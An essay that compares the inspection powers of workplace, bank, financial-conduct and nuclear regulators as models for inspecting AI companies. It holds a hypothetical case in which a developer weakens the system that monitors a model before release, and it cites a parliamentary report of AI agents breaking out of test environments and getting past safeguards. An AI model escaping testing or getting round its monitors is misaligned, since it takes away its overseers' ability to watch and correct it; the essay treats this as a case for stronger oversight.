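# Legal powers to enter, question and demand documents at AI companies

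## What an inspection power consists of

An inspection power is a legal right for a public official to examine how an organisation works, whether or not the organisation agrees. Governments have long given such powers to the officials who supervise banks, nuclear sites, factories and hospitals, but officials who oversee artificial intelligence mostly lack them. Under the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, an inspector from the Care Quality Commission, the regulator of hospitals and care homes in England, can enter a hospital, interview its staff in private and copy its records. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, can do these things at an AI company only if the company agrees. AISI "is not a regulator", as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In *Britain's AI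 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that no law lets AISI compel companies to share a model, and that it lost early access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold them back.

### The default rule against entry

In English law, an official has no more right than anyone else to enter private premises, so the official needs either the occupier's permission or a legal power to enter. Lawyers usually trace this rule to Entick v Carrington (1765), a case about officials who searched a writer's house and took his papers.

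On 11 November 1762, Nathan Carrington and three other royal messengers entered the house of John Entick in Stepney. They carried a warrant from the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, which named Entick as an author of the *Monitor*, a weekly paper that the government considered seditious. According to the report of *Entick v. Carrington* in Howell's State Trials, they stayed four hours, searched a bureau, a writing desk and several drawers, read his papers and took some of them away. Entick sued for trespass. The jury put the damages at £300 and left the question of law to the judges.

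Lord Camden, the chief justice who gave judgment in 1765, based his reasoning on property rights. Anyone who enters another person's land without permission commits a trespass, even if they damage only the grass, and must point to a law that excuses it. If there is no such law, the owner wins. Camden found none that allowed a secretary of state to have a man's papers seized. Counsel for the messengers replied that ministers had issued similar warrants for decades and that printers and booksellers had quietly submitted. Camden doubted that these points deserved to be called arguments. By the same reasoning, AI developers that have let officials test their models do not give those officials a right to further cooperation, however long the testing has gone on.

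The exact wording of the judgment is uncertain. Lincoln's Inn, the London barristers' society, which holds a manuscript report of the case, notes that the printed version with the famous lines did not appear until 1781, and that two manuscripts closer in date to the decision lack them. Nobody disputes that Entick won, and the case influenced the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. According to *Entick v. Carrington*, an essay in the London Review of Books, one lasting effect of this and related cases was the rule that ministers had no authority to issue search or arrest warrants, except possibly for high treason.

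A power of entry is an official's legal right to enter premises without the occupier's consent. Parliament has created these powers one statute at a time. The government's guidance page *Powers of entry* records that ministers reviewed 1,237 of them in 2013 and 2014 and agreed to cut the total to 912. Some of the remaining powers apply to an AI company's offices, as they do to any other workplace, but they exist for other purposes. For example, a safety inspector checking the wiring has no authority to ask how the company decided to release a model.

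### The parts of a power

Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which sets out what safety inspectors may do in British workplaces, is a useful example because it contains nearly every element an inspection power can have.

An inspection power begins with a trigger, the condition that must hold before an official may act. A workplace inspector may enter to enforce the safety laws in their charge if they have reason to believe that entry is necessary for that purpose, even if nobody suspects an offence. A stricter law can require suspicion, or a judge's approval, before each visit. The choice matters for AI because an official who must first show grounds for suspicion needs someone inside the company to supply them.

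A statute also has to define which places and people the power covers. Section 20 covers any premises that the inspector has reason to believe it is necessary to enter. Other statutes list particular kinds of premises or exclude private homes. Definitions based on buildings suit AI companies poorly, because a company's models may run in another firm's data centre, its engineers may work from home, and its headquarters may be abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that firms in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models and so are outside British jurisdiction. A statute can partly address this problem by requiring people to produce records wherever they keep them, as the hospital inspector's power does.

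How much notice inspectors give depends more on judgment than on law. The Home Office's *Code of Practice* (2014), to which officials must have regard when they use most British powers of entry, recommends reasonable notice, usually at least 48 hours. Under the Code, an inspector with the right power may arrive unannounced if a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit. The Code adds that surprise may be necessary at institutions to see how the place works on an ordinary day, "rather than a manufactured or pre-prepared impression". Officials do not have to give notice after an accident while they urgently need to find the cause.

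An information power is a legal right to require a person or company to provide documents, data or answers, and an official can use it by letter or in person. Under section 20, it covers the records that safety law requires an employer to keep and any other documents the inspector needs to see for the investigation, and the inspector may copy them. Section 20 was written in 1974 and refers to "books or documents". Newer statutes tend to mention computers, and the hospital inspector may check how a computer works as well as read what is on it.

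Section 20 gives inspectors unusually strong powers to question people. An inspector may require anyone who seems able to give relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The person answering may choose one companion, and the inspector decides who else may stay in the room. A company's lawyer can therefore sit in only if the employee picks that lawyer or the inspector allows it. Not every power to interview people obliges them to answer.

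The inspector may also take apart, test or keep safe from tampering any article or substance that appears to have caused danger or to be likely to, after consulting suitable people about the dangers of the test itself. The inspector may forbid anyone to disturb a room or a machine during the examination. If an article poses an imminent danger of serious injury, the inspector may seize it and make it harmless, by destroying it if necessary, according to *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It is doubtful that a court would treat the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, as an "article". But the underlying ideas can be applied fairly well to AI. For example, the equivalent of an order to leave a machine alone is an order to preserve logs and old versions of a model.

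Without a penalty, people could ignore these powers. A person commits an obstruction offence by blocking an inspector, or refusing a lawful demand, without a reasonable excuse. Inspectors can rarely break down a door, since the Home Office tells officials to use reasonable force only where the statute expressly permits it. A workplace inspector who expects serious obstruction may, however, bring a constable. Inspectors usually have to rely on the threat of prosecution, and the penalty can be small. The explanatory notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2008* give the maximum fine for obstructing a hospital inspector as £2,500. A criminal conviction might well worry an individual manager, but a fine of that size is negligible to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

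Safeguards protect the people being inspected. Camden complained that the Halifax warrant let the messengers act before anyone had heard the accused, with no independent witness, and take every paper in the house while leaving the owner no proof of what had gone. Safeguards have to prevent such abuses, and the Home Office's Code addresses most of them. Under the Code, officials should identify themselves, explain their powers, give the occupier details of what they seize and return originals if a copy will do. They should also consider beforehand whether a less intrusive method would work, because entry can engage the rights to private life and to possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights. A breach of the Code is not in itself unlawful, but a court may take into account an official's failure to have regard to it.

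Some safeguards are stronger because they take the decision away from the inspector. When a warrant is needed, a court decides in advance whether the official may enter, and under the Code the official should first check that the information behind the application is accurate, recent and not given maliciously. Section 20 requires no warrant, but an inspector using it cannot compel a document that its holder could withhold from the High Court under legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Privilege would ordinarily cover a law firm's advice about an engineer's warning, but not the engineer's warning to her manager. A company that takes awkward safety questions to lawyers early can therefore reduce what an inspector gets to read.

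The other classic protection is the privilege against self-incrimination, which means that the state may not force people to supply evidence of their own guilt. This conflicts with a duty to answer questions. Under Section 20, the witness must answer, but no court may admit the answer as evidence against the witness or the witness's spouse or civil partner. The section does not mention documents or the witness's employer. An engineer could therefore describe her own mistake without her answer being used as evidence against her, but it could still be used against the company.

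### Four kinds of access

Arguments about "access" to AI companies often treat four different activities as one: testing a product, demanding documents, entering premises and questioning people. AISI mainly does testing. Its staff give a model tasks, often before release, and see what it does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit this work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Testing is worthwhile, but it provides information about the model and very little about the company.

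The gap matters for safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk. A model could pass every test an institute can devise because engineers warned their managers about a fault and the managers delayed the release to fix it, or because the managers ignored the warning and the testers happened to miss the fault. The score would be the same, so to tell one company from the other, an official has to find out who knew what, when they knew it, and what they did next.

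Documents are useful because people wrote them before anyone was asking questions. But an official who demands documents has to know roughly what to ask for, and the company's own staff usually carry out the search. Entry makes up for some of this because a visitor can notice things that nobody thought to list, such as an alarm that rings all afternoon without anyone getting up. Questioning can uncover what nobody wrote down, such as why people in a meeting changed their minds or whether a junior engineer felt able to object. However, people who know that an inspector may one day read their messages may put fewer worries in them. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers are partial remedies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists whistleblower protection as insufficient in Britain, separately from the lack of powers over model access and the lack of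 independent checks on safety claims.

In October 2026 the same committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain that they had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Such testimony is valuable, but it comes from people who no longer work at the companies. AISI, which gave evidence later in the session, had no power to demand the messages and minutes that might have confirmed or refuted the former employees' accounts.

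### The test case

One hypothetical inspection can be used to compare regimes as different as bank supervision and the EU AI Act. It takes place at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The company runs a monitoring system, software that tracks what a model does and flags dangerous behaviour for people to review. Shortly before the release of a new model, somebody weakens that system. Staff notice and warn about it in internal messages, but the company releases the model anyway. The scenario is plausible, since the committee's report describes AI agents that have already broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

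An inspector learns of the affair and does not know whether the warnings were right. The change may have been a sensible repair to a system that raised too many false alarms. To find out, the inspector makes four requests:

1. to enter the company's office;
2. to interview the engineers in private;
3. to read the messages, and the minutes of the meetings that dealt with the release;
4. to examine the model and its logs.

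Only the fourth power resembles what AI safety institutes do now, and even there the logs go beyond an ordinary model test. The logs might show that the number of flagged incidents fell sharply on a particular day, but not whether anyone in charge understood why. The messages could show that a manager received the warning, and the minutes could show whether the people who approved the release discussed it. If the minutes don't mention it, the engineers may be able to explain why, provided they can speak without their manager in the room. Entry is the hardest of the four to justify, because a company can send files and a model electronically. But entry lets the inspector see how staff use the monitoring system on a working day and ask for records the company never mentioned.

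Inspectors may also get access too late for it to be useful. Companies routinely delete old logs and messages, and engineers change jobs. A right to read messages is worth much less if the company can contest it in court for a year and nobody has ordered the company to keep the messages.

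## Bank examiners and financial conduct regulators

Bank supervisors have some of the oldest and broadest inspection powers still in use. The US Congress created national banks during the Civil War, and an act of June 1864 provided for examiners to inspect them. The examiners' power is now in section 481 of title 12 of the United States Code, and govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* gives its text and history. An examiner may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, decides how often to send examiners.

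Congress extended examiners' power to a bank's affiliates in 1933, so that they could see how dealings with related companies affected the bank. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank can lose its charter or be fined up to $5,000 a day, a maximum that was $100 until 1989. AI developers often divide their work among several legal entities, and penalizing one company for a related company's refusal would discourage them from using a subsidiary to keep records from inspectors.

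The section also lets the Comptroller impose an unusual sanction, publishing a bank's examination report, if the bank has not followed the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. The Comptroller must give 90 days' notice before publishing. Publication is a threat only because examination reports are otherwise secret.

### Permanent teams and confidential findings

The largest American banks have supervisors assigned to them all year. The Comptroller's office has long kept examiners in the offices of the biggest national banks, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at reactors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some banks directly. It gives each large firm a dedicated team from one of its regional Reserve Banks.

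The Federal Reserve described these teams' work in its 2023 review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The teams meet regularly with managers, read the internal risk reports that managers use, and share information with other supervisors. They also examine particular subjects, sometimes asking several banks the same questions so that supervisors can compare the answers. The Federal Reserve rates each large firm at least once a year. When examiners find a problem, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent.

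A permanent team can notice changes that a visitor would miss. Someone who reads the same risk report every month will see when the bank drops a figure or starts calculating it differently. But people who work beside a bank's managers for years may come to share their view of what is normal.

Banks are not allowed to publish their ratings or the examiners' findings. One reason is that depositors who learned of a poor rating might withdraw their money, which could cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Another is that managers will say less to an examiner if competitors and litigants can read it later. American courts recognise a bank examination privilege largely for this second reason. Congress also lets a bank show a legally privileged document to a federal supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one common reason for refusing to hand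 such documents over.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether supervisors are doing their job. The public could read Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory record only because the Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen confidential documents after the bank failed. The argument that disclosure could cause a bank run hardly applies to AI developers, which have no depositors. The argument that secrecy encourages candour does apply, and secrecy would also protect details that could help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards. Neither reason would justify hiding that an inspector had found a serious problem the company had not fixed.

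### The British powers, step by step

Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out similar powers in steps, from a letter to a police search. A firm needs authorisation under the Act to take deposits, sell insurance or do most other financial business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

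The regulators ordinarily demand information under section 165. Either regulator may write to an authorised firm and require specified information or documents by a deadline, as long as it reasonably needs them for its work. An official with written authorisation can demand them without delay. The power also covers firms that have given up their authorisation and connected persons, such as other companies in the same group. Like American bank examiners, the regulator does not need to suspect a breach.

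When the regulator lacks the time or expertise to answer a question itself, it can use section 166 to require a skilled person report, a review by an outside expert that the firm pays for. According to *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA commissioned 31 of these reviews that year. Twelve dealt with financial crime, four with governance, accountability, strategy and culture, and one with technology. The FCA completed 19 reviews during the year at a total cost of £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each. The Prudential Regulation Authority publishes its figures separately.

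Such reviews could suit AI, because a government body can rarely match the salaries of people who know how to audit a frontier developer. But the FCA chose the reviewer in only five of the 31 cases, and the firm under review chose in the other 26. The Act still requires the regulator to approve any reviewer it does not nominate, and the FCA always sets the scope. Eleven companies did all the work. A reviewer that hopes for more business from the industry has some reason to be lenient. American plans for outside auditors at AI companies face the same problem, which researchers have studied in trials of who should choose and pay auditors.

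The regulator starts a formal investigation by appointing investigators. It can do this under section 167 if it has good reason to look into a firm's business or ownership, or under section 168 if circumstances suggest that someone may have committed one of the listed offences or breaches, such as insider dealing. Section 169 lets it appoint an investigator at the request of a regulator abroad. Section 170 normally entitles the person under investigation to written notice, but the regulator can withhold it in some cases, such as when notice would probably frustrate the investigation.

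Sections 171 to 173 let investigators compel people to attend interviews and answer questions. In a general investigation, they can summon the firm under investigation and anyone connected with it, including its employees. In investigations of suspected offences, they can also summon outsiders who may know something relevant. Section 175 lets investigators copy documents, ask for explanations of them, demand them from a third party who holds them, and require a person who fails to produce a document to say where it is. As with workplace inspections, legally privileged communications are protected.

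### What compelled answers can be used for

A person in one of these interviews cannot stay silent to avoid self-incrimination. Under section 174, however, prosecutors in a criminal trial generally cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it, unless that person raises it first or the charge is giving false information. The FCA also cannot rely on such answers when it seeks to penalise the speaker for market abuse. It can use them in other regulatory proceedings, so an employee's answers may help the FCA fine her or ban her from the industry.

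The limit on criminal trials follows a 1996 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors read his answers to the jury. The court held that this made his trial unfair. The workplace safety law described earlier protects witnesses more, since it keeps their answers out of all proceedings against them. An engineer at an AI company would probably speak more freely under that rule than under section 174.

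Compelled interviews can also damage a prosecution in another country. In 2017 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, two former Rabobank traders accused of manipulating the Libor interest rate. The FCA had compelled both men to testify, and a key prosecution witness had read transcripts of their testimony. The court held that the Fifth Amendment forbids the use of compelled testimony in an American trial, even if a foreign government compelled it. Since most frontier developers are American, a British AI regulator with this power would need to agree with American prosecutors on who interviews whom and who may read the transcripts.

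### Warrants, penalties and licences

Section 176 provides for entry by force. Under the current text of *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, a justice of the peace may issue a warrant after hearing evidence on oath that there are reasonable grounds to believe one of three things:

- someone has failed to comply with an information requirement, and the material is on the premises;
- an authorised firm, or another person on a short list, has relevant material on its premises and would refuse a demand for it, or would remove, tamper with or destroy it;
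- someone has committed one of the more serious offences in section 168, the premises hold evidence of it, and a demand would meet with refusal or destruction.

The warrant authorises a police constable to enter and search the premises, take or copy documents, and use reasonable force. The constable can also require anyone there to explain a document or say where to find it. FCA staff named in the warrant may accompany the constable and exercise these powers, but only under the constable's supervision.

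Under section 177, if someone ignores a requirement without a reasonable excuse, a court can treat the failure as contempt, which can lead to prison. If a company fails to comply, the court can also punish its directors and officers. The section also makes it an offence to knowingly give false or misleading information, or to destroy or hide documents that one suspects are relevant to an investigation. These offences carry up to two years in prison. The penalties are much heavier than the £2,500 fine for obstructing a hospital inspector.

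Regulators that prosecute someone for destroying evidence still have to convince a jury. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority prosecuted Konstantin Vishnyak, a former banker, for deleting WhatsApp from his phone during an insider-dealing investigation, and a jury acquitted him in 2020.

Supervisors seldom need a warrant to enter an authorised firm. A 2010 legal note from Mondaq distinguishes raids by the FCA's predecessor from the regulator's general right to visit the firms it supervises. The FCA's rules require firms to deal with it openly and to admit its representatives to their business premises during reasonable hours, with or without notice. A firm that refused entry would break those rules and raise doubts about whether the FCA could supervise it effectively, which is a condition of authorisation. The FCA can restrict or cancel a firm's permission to do business. A bank that lost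 its permission would have to close, so banks rarely dispute entry.

Warrants therefore matter most against people outside the licensing system, such as unlicensed dealers and suspected fraudsters, and in the few cases where a licensed firm might destroy evidence. AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model in Britain. If Parliament copied section 165 for AI without requiring a licence, the regulator would have to rely on courts and penalties much sooner than the FCA does.

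### How supervisors with full access failed

Three reviews describe financial supervisors who had ample legal powers and still did not prevent serious failures.

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, paid his clients with other clients' money for years until his fraud collapsed in December 2008. In August 2009, H. David Kotz, the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reported on how the agency had handled the case. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. Its staff, many of them inexperienced, caught him in contradictions but accepted implausible explanations. They never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place. They once drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but didn't send it because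 they thought the data would take too long to review. Meanwhile, Madoff cited the examinations to reassure hesitant investors.

An inspector who relies on records supplied by the inspected company can be misled in the same way. Inspectors of an AI developer might check its records against the logs of the cloud company whose computers run the model. Kotz's finding about the investors also points to a risk of partial inspections in general, since a developer could advertise that the government had "examined" it when officials had looked at very little.

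The second review concerned the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. Beim interviewed dozens of its employees and concluded that the main obstacle was its own culture. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who pushed for a consensus that weakened the findings. According to a later Federal Reserve summary, Beim's 2009 draft also said that supervisors deferred to banks, especially in profitable years, and had drifted into reviewing a bank's procedures for managing risk instead of the risk itself.

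Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which became public in 2014. She alleged that her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, but her account closely resembles what Beim heard from dozens of people.

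### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, is the clearest case of examiners seeing a problem and acting too slowly. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied on large uninsured deposits and had invested heavily in securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to take out another $100 billion the next day. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

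According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review, examiners in 2020, 2021 and 2022 identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank failed. The central bank's inspector general noted that the bank's overall rating did not fall until August 2022, although several examinations had revealed weaknesses (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

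The bank had 31 open findings when it closed, about three times the average for similar banks. According to a list in the Federal Reserve's review, thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand), and only one concerned interest rate risk. The list gives some support to a witness who told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had become distracted from the core risks to a bank's finances and were behaving more like management consultants. But examiners did look at liquidity, and the bank left those six findings unresolved for more than a year.

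When the bank's internal measurements showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind the measurements instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it adjusted its monitoring system until fewer incidents appeared.

Officials disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, partly blamed a change in policy under his predecessor and looser rules after a 2018 law. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's supervisory workforce also shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

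Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's post, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported its first findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026. Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022 but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. It rejected the explanation based on the 2018 law. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a second set of findings, which gave staff more credit for taking action and blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks.

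The new review deserves some caution. The Federal Reserve had not released the full text of the first report when Bowman announced its findings. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleged a conflict of interest, because Randal Quarles, whose policies Barr had criticised, had chaired another report for the same firm. Still, both reviews agree that lack of access was not the problem. The examiners could already see the bank's books, but they lacked a clear rule about who had to decide, by when, and on how much evidence.

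### Examining a bank's culture

After the 2008 crisis, some supervisors tried to assess the behaviour that leads to bad decisions. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, started in 2011 and hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank cites the Dutch work and similar efforts in Australia, Canada, Ireland and Singapore as a possible model. It lists complacency, overconfidence, short-term thinking and a lack of effective challenge among the attitudes these methods can detect.

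A Dutch review usually begins with a question, such as how a bank's board takes large strategic decisions. Supervisors read minutes and other internal documents, survey staff, and interview directors and people further down the organisation. They may then sit in on a board meeting to see who speaks, who interrupts, and what happens when someone disagrees. Finally, they describe the pattern to the board and ask it to respond. Each method has a weakness. Minutes leave out tone, interviewees tidy up their answers, and directors behave better when a supervisor is in the room. If the minutes record no disagreement for a year and junior staff independently say that the chief executive punishes it, the supervisors have reason to believe the staff.

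Reviewing a bank's culture takes deeper access than checking its balance sheet, but not necessarily a special legal power. Dutch administrative law already lets supervisors enter business premises, demand information and inspect records, and obliges people to cooperate. It does not expressly mention watching a board at work, and a bank could make that awkward. Banks probably cooperate in large part because the supervisor has power over their licences. It is hard to prove whether these reviews prevent failures, because nobody can observe the same bank without one. They at least let supervisors raise a problem before it appears in the accounts.

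### The test case under bank-style powers

Suppose a frontier developer held a licence and faced the same powers as a bank. The inspector investigating the weakened monitoring system could enter the office under the terms of the licence. A notice under a rule like section 165 would cover the warnings, the minutes and the logs, and an authorised official could demand them at once. An investigator could compel the engineers to answer questions, and nothing in the Act would entitle their manager to attend. The American power over "all the affairs" of a bank would probably extend to the model itself. It is less clear that the British power would, because a duty to supply information and documents does not clearly oblige a company to run tests on a model for the inspector.

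A permanent team might not need a tip-off. If it received the monitoring figures every month, it would see the number of flagged incidents drop and could ask why before the release. The inspector would then face the same problem that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank failed to overcome. The engineers' warnings might be wrong, the company would have a plausible explanation, and waiting for more evidence would feel safer than intervening. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. A developer can approve and release a model in less than a month, so an AI inspector would need an answer within days from someone with authority to delay the release.

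## Nuclear inspectors: resident staff and international safeguards

Two kinds of inspector visit nuclear plants. National safety inspectors check whether a company runs its reactor safely. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation affiliated with the United Nations, check whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Proposals about AI often combine these two jobs. In May 2023, for example, three leaders of OpenAI called for something like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems and test whether they met safety standards. The IAEA publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, but it sends expert teams to review a plant's safety only when a government asks. The inspections that governments must accept check nuclear material. Someone who wants to know why a company ignored an engineer's warning needs the powers of a national safety inspector.

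### Access to American reactors

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a civilian reactor. Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC inspect licensed activities, require companies to keep records, and summon witnesses and documents by subpoena. The NRC has used this authority to set detailed duties for licence holders.

The main inspection rule is section 50.70 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025. A company that holds or has applied for a licence must let inspectors examine the related records, premises and activities. On request, it must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them, with a suggested size of 250 square feet at a site with one reactor. Resident inspectors, who are based permanently at the plant, must have "immediate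 unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", though they must identify themselves and follow the rules on security and radiation. At a power reactor, the company must ensure that its staff and contractors do not tell anyone on site that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

Companies and inspectors soon disagreed about what the access rule required. In October 1979 the owner of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote to the NRC after an inspector questioned the plant's entry procedures. In *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the NRC lawyer Bachmann (1980) stressed the word "equivalent" when considering plants that required training before entry. The same word could limit inspectors at an AI company. Few employees of a frontier developer can open the files containing a model's weights, so an inspector with access equivalent to a regular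 employee's might not be able to open them either.

Part 19 of the regulations allows inspectors to talk privately with workers about radiation protection and other matters the rules cover, according to eCFR's *Consultation with workers during inspections*. Under a neighbouring NRC rule, the company may send someone to accompany the inspector during the rest of the visit, but not during these conversations. Workers may also approach an inspector, and other provisions forbid the company to punish them for it. A worker can decline to talk, in which case the NRC needs a subpoena.

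The NRC worried that employees would be less candid in compelled interviews if the company's lawyer also represented them. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's first rule for excluding such lawyers. Under the replacement, an official may exclude a lawyer from a subpoenaed interview only with concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry. British workplace inspectors have more control over who attends an interview.

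### Inspectors who stay

The resident programme began as a small trial in June 1974, when the NRC's predecessor placed two inspectors where they could cover four reactor sites between them, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and began sending residents to 20 sites the next year. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the programme more urgent but also took staff away from it, and by the end of September the NRC had only 40 inspectors at resident sites, against a target of 49. After the accident, the NRC planned to place at least one resident at every site, and by 1981 it had done so at all operating plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

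Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they read the control room log, watch operators and repair crews, ask employees about safety concerns, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it has recorded. They sometimes come at night or at weekends. If they find something serious, they tell the plant's operators and their own managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action.

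Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to stop them becoming too close to the people they inspect. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and moves them after seven years at most. These rules address the same risk that bank supervisors face with permanent teams, but the seven-year limit also means that inspectors leave when they know the plant best.

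Britain relies less on resident inspectors. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) generally assigns inspectors to sites that they visit regularly. Their powers come from Schedule 8 of the *Energy Act 2013*. An authorised inspector may enter any premises at a reasonable time if he or she has reason to believe that entry is necessary. The inspector may enter at any hour if the situation may be dangerous or if delay might harm nuclear security. Entering a private home requires a warrant unless there may be danger. ONR decides which powers each inspector holds and can change them in writing.

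Most of the schedule's other powers resemble those of the workplace safety inspectors described earlier. They include the power to issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that involves a risk of serious injury. An American resident inspector has to persuade the NRC to issue an order instead.

### Davis-Besse

Two resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized cavity in the 80-ton lid, where the acid had gone through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised cooling water, and it had started to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's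 *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed.

The cooling water was leaking through a cracked tube in the head, and it contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Leaking coolant usually turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little damage, but acid that stays wet can eat through carbon steel at up to four inches a year. Engineers had known about both the cracking and the corrosion for more than a decade.

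Unexplained leakage from the cooling system was one of many signs. It rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, well above its old level. Nobody treated the leakage as urgent because the NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the crack responsible for the cavity leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

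Acid also settled on the air coolers around the reactor. They had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and the task became routine maintenance. Filters in the radiation monitors, which had lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day or two. A laboratory found rust in the filters and suggested the rust came from a small steam leak. In 1999 NRC inspectors noted the clogged filters and the rust in their reports and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

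The resident inspectors had most of the important facts by the spring of 2000. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* recounts that the senior resident learned of acid deposits on the vessel head but neither followed this up nor told his supervisor. He trusted the company to deal with it. A FirstEnergy official told investigators he had shown one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought them significant at the time. FirstEnergy's records then stated that workers had cleaned the head when they had not finished, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have concluded that the company had solved the problem.

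The task force concluded that the NRC, the company and the industry could have prevented the damage. It blamed all three for failing to learn from leaks at other plants, the company for giving safety problems too little attention, and the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew. Managers in the regional office were preoccupied with plants that had worse reputations, and discussed Davis-Besse less because they considered it a "good performer". The NRC's special procedure for inspecting a plant's precautions against boric acid was optional, and inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. Under a new oversight system that began in 2000, inspectors could report only issues that were more than minor, and the leaks no longer appeared in their reports.

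The NRC had one more chance in 2001, when workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut FirstEnergy's plant but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February 2002.

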